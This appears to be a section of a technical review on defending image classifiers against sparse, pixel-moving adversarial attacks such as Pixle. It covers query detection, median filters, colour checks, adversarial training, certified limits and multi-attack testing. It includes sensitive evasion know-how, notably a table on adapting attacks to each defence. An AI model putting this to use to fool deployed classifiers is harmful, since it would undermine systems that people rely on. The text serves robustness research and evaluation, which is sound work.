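A defender can make the attacker's search harder, clean up the submitted image, retrain the classifier, or prove that no small change to an image alters its label. Most of these defences apply in the same way whether an attack moves pixels or changes their colours. The main exception is a check on colours, which may catch a recoloured pixel but miss a moved one.

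### Limiting and watching the queries

The easiest defence is to return less information and allow fewer queries. Returning only labels, without scores, stops Pixle in its published form, but not label-only attacks such as RLGPA. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) notes that a defender can also truncate the scores or add noise to them.

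Query limits have to be very tight to stop Pixle on small images. On the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, Pomponi and colleagues report an average of 119 queries with a standard deviation of 141, so at most 2.5% of the attacks can have taken more than 1,000. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries a day could fool about eight such images in that time. A targeted attack with dense noise needs a median of 11,550 queries, which would take 12 days under the same limit.

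A defender can also look for the near-identical images that a search produces. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, do this in four steps:

1. Round every colour value coarsely, which erases most faint noise.
2. Write the image out as one long list of values, and slide a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 window positions.
3. Compute a hash (a short code that changes completely if any value changes) for each window, using a secret number, and keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
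4. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with that of any earlier query.

In both kinds of attack, the queries have similar fingerprints, but for different reasons. Rounding hides the dense noise of an additive attack. A copied pixel survives rounding but falls in only 22 of the 3,053 windows. A Pixle candidate that copies nine scattered pixels therefore changes about 6% of the windows and should still share about 46 of its 50 hashes with the image it started from, which the model has already seen. That is above both thresholds that Li and colleagues analyse, 25 and 40. The average default patch in Torchattacks, with 36 pixels, would leave about 37 shared hashes, which is below the threshold of 40 but still above 25.

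These are estimates, because Li and colleagues tested only attacks that make dense changes. Blacklight detected most of those after two to six queries, and rejecting the flagged queries reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. But the attackers in those tests didn't adjust their queries to the detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) shows that attackers who first probe which queries a detector treats as similar can get past four such detectors, including Blacklight.

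The other difficulty is false alarms, since any detector that relies on similarity alone will flag stills from a fixed security camera as an attack. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check, which tests whether the scores of similar queries depend on one another over time, as they do when an attack bases each query on earlier answers. On mixed sequences, their detector found every attack with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing detector. They tested it on SimBA, Square Attack and two label-only attacks. Pixle's Restart-Iterative schedule could be harder to catch this way, because the candidates within a restart don't depend on one another's scores.

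No query detector helps against an attacker who builds the image on a surrogate and submits it once.

### Filtering the image

A median filter replaces each value with the middle one of its neighbourhood. Suppose an attack has put a bright pixel in the centre of a plain grey area, where the original value was 0.50:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
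| Row 2 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Row 3 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The nine values in order are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.95. The median is the fifth, 0.51, so the filter almost restores the original value. The result is the same whether the attack copied the bright pixel from elsewhere in the image or created it.

The filter fails once changed pixels make up a majority of the neighbourhood. If an attack pastes a solid 3 × 3 bright square onto the grey area, the filter removes the four corners, because each has only four bright values in its neighbourhood. The other five pixels have six or nine, so they stay bright. Dense noise can survive completely. If it raises all nine values by 0.03, the median also rises by 0.03, and Square Attack adds uniform blocks of this kind. Noise with a random sign at each pixel partly cancels out.

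Pixle scatters the pixels it changes, which makes the attack easy for this filter to counter. If 27 changed pixels are placed at random in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a given one has four changed neighbours is less than one in 10,000.

Experiments on other sparse attacks gave similar results. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a 2 × 2 median filter raised accuracy to over 75% on adversarial images from four L0 attacks. The paper also tests a coarser colour scale. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this defence as effective against L2 and L-infinity attacks but less so against L0 attacks. A pixel with a value of 0.95, for example, is still bright after rounding to the nearest of 16 levels.

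Smoothing can also stop dense noise that only just fools the classifier. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) found the 2 × 2 median to be almost always the best filter against Carlini and Wagner's attacks, including the dense ones, and attributes this partly to those attacks changing the image as little as possible. Pixle also stops as soon as the label changes, so a filter may restore the original label even if it removes only some of the changed pixels.

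The implementation in that paper takes the larger of the two middle values in each 2 × 2 window, so two bright pixels in a window survive, while two dark ones disappear. An attacker could use this difference.

These results give little evidence about an attacker who knows about the filter. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) treats the median filter as part of the classifier and uses gradients to attack the two together. It concludes that smoothing alone is ineffective against such an attacker, and that larger filters didn't force the attacker to make larger changes to images of handwritten digits. A rearranging attacker could adapt by copying each patch as a solid block instead of scattering its pixels. The filter would remove only the four corners of a 5 × 5 block of one bright colour on a plain background.

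### Checking the colours

Histogram comparisons miss true swaps, which don't change the histogram, and are hard to use even against copied pixels. Copying nine pixels in a CIFAR-10 image shifts at most 0.9% of the histogram, and detecting this change requires the original image, which a service receiving a photograph usually doesn't have.

Without the original image, a defender can look for unusual colours. Sparse-RS changes pixels to one of eight extreme colours, such as pure green or magenta, and 50 such specks would stand out in most photographs. Pixle would pass this check because it copies pixels whose colours already occur in the picture. A defender who tested the check only against Sparse-RS would therefore think it much stronger than it is. Comparing each pixel with its neighbours works better, since a misplaced pixel usually differs from its surroundings even if its colour occurs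 elsewhere in the picture. However, sharp edges and fine textures will trigger false alarms.

### Moving pixels as a defence

Some defences also rearrange pixels. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) overwrites randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly in regions that matter little to the classifier. It then smooths the result with a wavelet filter, which removes weak fine detail. An ordinary image usually keeps its label when 1% of its pixels change in this way.

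Deflection is unlikely to remove many of Pixle's changes. If the defence overwrites 1% of the pixels, it would remove about one of the 98.5 pixels that Pixle changes on average on the ImageNet VGG16. Any protection would have to come from the wavelet filter or from the randomness, which makes the same image's score vary between queries. An attacker can reduce that variation by averaging several queries. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% with an attack adapted to the defence. Targeted attacks produced the target label in at least nine of ten runs for 97% of images.

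Another defence shuffles the pixels inside small blocks according to a secret key and trains the classifier on images shuffled the same way. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) found that larger blocks lowered accuracy. The key hides the true gradient, but Pixle doesn't use gradients. Shuffling is a fixed permutation, so changing nine pixels in the submitted image changes nine in the shuffled one. A uniformly random destination also stays uniformly random after shuffling. Pixle can therefore run without the key, and shuffling helps only if the retrained classifier is less sensitive to such changes.

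Ben Hamouda (2023), in *Reordering image pixels to defend against adversarial attacks*, instead used reordered images as extra training data, and reports better accuracy against two dense gradient attacks. These results don't show whether the defence works against attacks that move pixels. Similarly, in work on one-pixel attacks, Morshed and colleagues list as a defence a network that reconstructs children's X-rays, but its reported 16% gain in accuracy was measured against PGD, a gradient attack, rather than a one-pixel attack.

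### Training with Wixle

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than its input. It needs a fast attack because the training program must attack new images in every round. Pomponi and colleagues developed Wixle for this purpose in their 2023 paper. Wixle keeps Pixle's restarts and its rule for accepting candidates, but uses the model's gradient to choose pixels.

At the start of each restart, Wixle computes the gradient of the classification loss and averages its absolute value over the three channels to get a value g for each pixel. It then draws the source pixel with probability proportional to g and the destination with probability proportional to 1/g, so it tends to overwrite pixels the classifier is less sensitive to with pixels it is more sensitive to.

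That choice of destination is backwards for a linear classifier, because a copy's effect depends on the weight at the destination, not at the source. In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, the two most damaging single copies overwrite the first or the last pixel. Wixle would pick each of these as the destination with probability 1/6, compared with 1/4 for a uniformly random choice. Yet Wixle fooled the networks on every image in the paper's main tests. Possible reasons are that real networks aren't linear, that the acceptance rule discards bad proposals, and that the code may differ from the printed formulas.

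During training, Pomponi and colleagues drop the search. Wixle moves a random 5% to 40% of the pixels at once (51 to 410 pixels on CIFAR-10) and keeps the result whether or not it fools the network. This method is closer to training on deliberately damaged images than to training on the worst case an attacker could find. The networks had 50 rounds of ordinary training, then 20 with Wixle. The paper gives the probability of attacking each image as "0.5%", which is probably a slip for 0.5. The stated aim was to attack an image differently each time it came up, but at 0.5%, nine out of ten training images would never have been attacked in 20 rounds.

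On CIFAR-10, this training left Pixle's success rate unchanged, but the attack needed about five times as many queries and changed more than three times as many pixels. An attack that used to take 120 queries and 27 pixels would now take about 600 queries and more than 80 pixels, or 8% of the image. A test that caps the changes at 50 pixels could therefore show a real improvement where an uncapped test shows none. The one-pixel attack and ScratchThat succeeded less often than before. On the small set of infrared photographs, Pixle's success rate fell, and the one-pixel attack no longer fooled the network on any image.

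The training also helped with ordinary image damage. Pomponi and colleagues tested 15 kinds, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. The average error fell for every kind, and only the strongest fog gave a worse result than before. The gains were largest for damage to individual pixels, such as Gaussian noise, and smaller for blur and fog, which mix neighbouring pixels.

It isn't clear how much of the gain is due to Wixle. The comparison was with the network before the 20 extra rounds, so some of it could come from longer training. Two controls would help: 20 more rounds of ordinary training, and 20 rounds in which pixels move at random without gradients.

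### Training against the worst few pixels

Pomponi and colleagues believed Wixle was the first L0 attack used in adversarial training, but *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) cites earlier training with PGD₀. Zhong and Liu developed a stronger gradient attack that chooses pixels and colours separately. It gives every pixel a score and changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step uses the gradient to adjust both the scores and the colours. If the selection stops changing while the attack is still failing, the attack resets the scores to random values.

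Zhong and Liu run 20 steps of this attack on each batch of training images. Their sAT method trains directly on the attacked images, while sTRADES uses the TRADES objective, which balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions on attacked ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, for these two networks, the attack can change up to 120 pixels in training and 20 in testing.

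The table gives the percentage of all CIFAR-10 test images that each classifier still gets right when an attack may change 20 pixels. For the dense and L1 training methods, it shows the best classifier in each group. L1 is the sum of all the changes to colour values.

| Training | No attack | Sparse-PGD (better of two versions) | Sparse-RS | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
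| Dense noise, L-infinity | 84.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Dense noise, L2 | 91.8 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| L1 | 80.7 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Training a classifier against dense noise gives it little protection against an attack that recolours 20 pixels, so passing an L-infinity test is weak evidence of robustness to this kind of attack. sTRADES does far better and loses only four points of accuracy on unmodified images. It should also make rearrangement attacks harder, because rearranging up to 20 pixels is one way of recolouring them. But nobody has reported testing it against Pixle, which usually changes more than 20 pixels when it uses 3 × 3 patches.

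### Certified limits

Even the sTRADES figure only measures resistance to three attacks. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no change to at most k pixels can alter the label of a particular image. By the containment argument, this includes any rearrangement that changes at most k pixels. A certificate for eight pixels therefore covers any eight single-pixel copies or four swaps, but not a full 3 × 3 patch, which can change nine pixels.

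Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get such certificates by hiding most of the image. Their classifier keeps a small random selection of pixels, marks the rest as missing, and labels what remains. It repeats this 10,000 times and returns the most common label. An attack on a few pixels can affect a vote only if the selection includes at least one of them. If the image has d pixels, each vote uses m of them, and the attacker changes k, the probability of that is

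Δ = 1 − C(d − k, m) / C(d, m)

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m pixels out of d. No class can gain or lose more than a share Δ of the votes, so the label is safe if the winning class has more than 0.5 + Δ.

For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, of which each vote uses 45, an attacker who changes eight pixels can affect about 38% of the votes. The label is therefore certain to survive if it has at least 88%. (The certificates hold with 95% confidence, because 10,000 votes only estimate the true shares.)

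| Dataset | Pixels kept per vote | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 45 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

These medians include misclassified images, which count as having no certificate. The CIFAR-10 median of seven pixels is about the number Pixle needs to change with one-pixel patches on an undefended ResNet, but far below the 27 it changes with 3 × 3 patches. More votes wouldn't raise the median to 27. With 75 pixels per vote, Δ passes 0.5 at ten changed pixels, so this method can't certify more than nine even if every vote agrees. Keeping only 25 pixels per vote raises that limit to 27 but lowers accuracy to 68.4%.

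Exact verification instead leaves an ordinary network unchanged and tries to prove that altering any k pixels cannot change its label. For a linear classifier, this means finding how far each pixel could lower the score and subtracting the k largest amounts. In the four-pixel classifier, the score is 1.1 and the amounts are 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so the label is safe if one pixel changes, which leaves a score of at least 0.2, but not if two change, which can lower it to −0.7. For a neural network, a verifier replaces the nonlinear parts with linear bounds. A digit image has about 2.4 trillion possible choices of five pixels, and the bounds may be too loose to prove anything about all of them at once. The verifier then divides the choices into smaller groups and tries again.

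Progress has been quick, but the networks are still small. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) used tighter bounds to make the best existing verifier about three times faster on its hardest tests. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) tested 11 networks, each on 100 images of digits or clothing. They excluded misclassified images and those with a known five-pixel attack, which left 740 cases. They verified 641 of these at five pixels, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier method. At six pixels they verified 367 of 646. On CIFAR-10 they tested only ten images, at three pixels, and verified four.

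### Testing with more than one attack

Without a certificate, a defence is only as credible as the attacks it has withstood. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations, and each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

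sAT and sTRADES show why the combination matters. In the tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the gradient attacks left 75–84% of images unbroken on these two networks, while Sparse-RS left only 35–61%. A tester who had used gradients alone would have greatly overstated the robustness of both. The two networks had trained against Sparse-PGD itself, and their gradients had become misleading: pixels that the gradient ranked as more damaging tended to be less so. But Sparse-RS alone isn't enough either. On XCiT, the hardened ImageNet transformer, it left 40.3% of images unbroken, while the better gradient attack left 30.5%.

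The same paper, from November 2026, combines the two approaches in one attack called gradient-guided random search. Like Sparse-RS, it keeps k pixels changed and exchanges some of them at each step, but the gradient influences what it proposes:

- It accepts an exchange only if the model's actual output improves, whatever the gradient predicted.
- It follows the gradient's ranking loosely when choosing new pixels. A pixel scoring two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one.
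- It follows the ranking more closely when choosing which pixels to restore, where the same difference makes a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be chosen, because the gradient is often more reliable there.
- It sets each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
- It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted an exchange.

The paper compares this attack with Sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The attack was significantly stronger in eight settings, weaker in one and not significantly different in nine, while using less than half of the maximum computation. Its acceptance rule matters most. When the attack accepted every exchange, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

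The older attacks are still useful alongside the new one. On sTRADES, Sparse-AutoAttack left 61.3% of images unbroken and the new attack left 58.0%, but only 56.3% survived both. On sAT, using both lowered the figure from 35.2% to 31.9%. The earlier robustness figures for these networks were therefore three to five points too high, and another good attack might lower them further.

### What Pixle would add

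The November 2026 paper mentions Pixle but doesn't run it. Pixle could break a few more images at the same pixel limit, but only because the existing attacks clearly don't always find a successful repainting where one exists.

The test takes little compute because the tester can run Pixle only on the images that survived every other attack, with one-pixel patches and no more restarts than the pixel limit. For sTRADES, that would be about 1,126 images (56.3% of 2,000). If Pixle broke none of them, its true success rate on such images would very probably be below 0.3%, and the tester could leave it out next time. Some of these images may have survived only because of the random seed, so running Sparse-RS on them again with a new seed would be a useful control.

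Pixle is more useful for testing defences that depend on colour. A check for extreme colours would reject most of the images that Sparse-RS and gradient-guided random search produce, so a classifier tested only with those attacks would look robust even though Pixle's copied pixels still fooled it.

More generally, an attack used to test a defence has to suit that defence. If a standard attack wasn't designed for the defence, its result mostly reflects whether the attacker took the defence into account, rather than how robust the defence is.

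| Defence | How to adapt a rearranging attack |
|---|---|
| Scores withheld | Start from a scrambled image with the wrong label and restore whole pixels |
| Detection of similar queries | Count rejected queries, vary the candidates to avoid matches, and also try a surrogate |
| Median filter | Search on the filtered classifier and copy patches as solid blocks |
| Histogram comparison | Swap pixels instead of copying them |
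| Random pixel deflection | Average several queries per candidate and recheck the final image at least ten times |
| Secret shuffling | Run Pixle unchanged, then a gradient attack that knows the key |
| Adversarial training | Add Sparse-RS and a gradient attack, and report results at several pixel limits |

The tester also needs to measure how much worse the classifier performs on unaltered images with the defence in place, including how many legitimate queries it rejects. For a certified classifier, an attack within the certified limit tests the software. If the attack succeeds against an exact proof, the software has a bug. Randomised certificates can, in rare cases, fail by chance, but repeated failures mean the code or the calculation is wrong.
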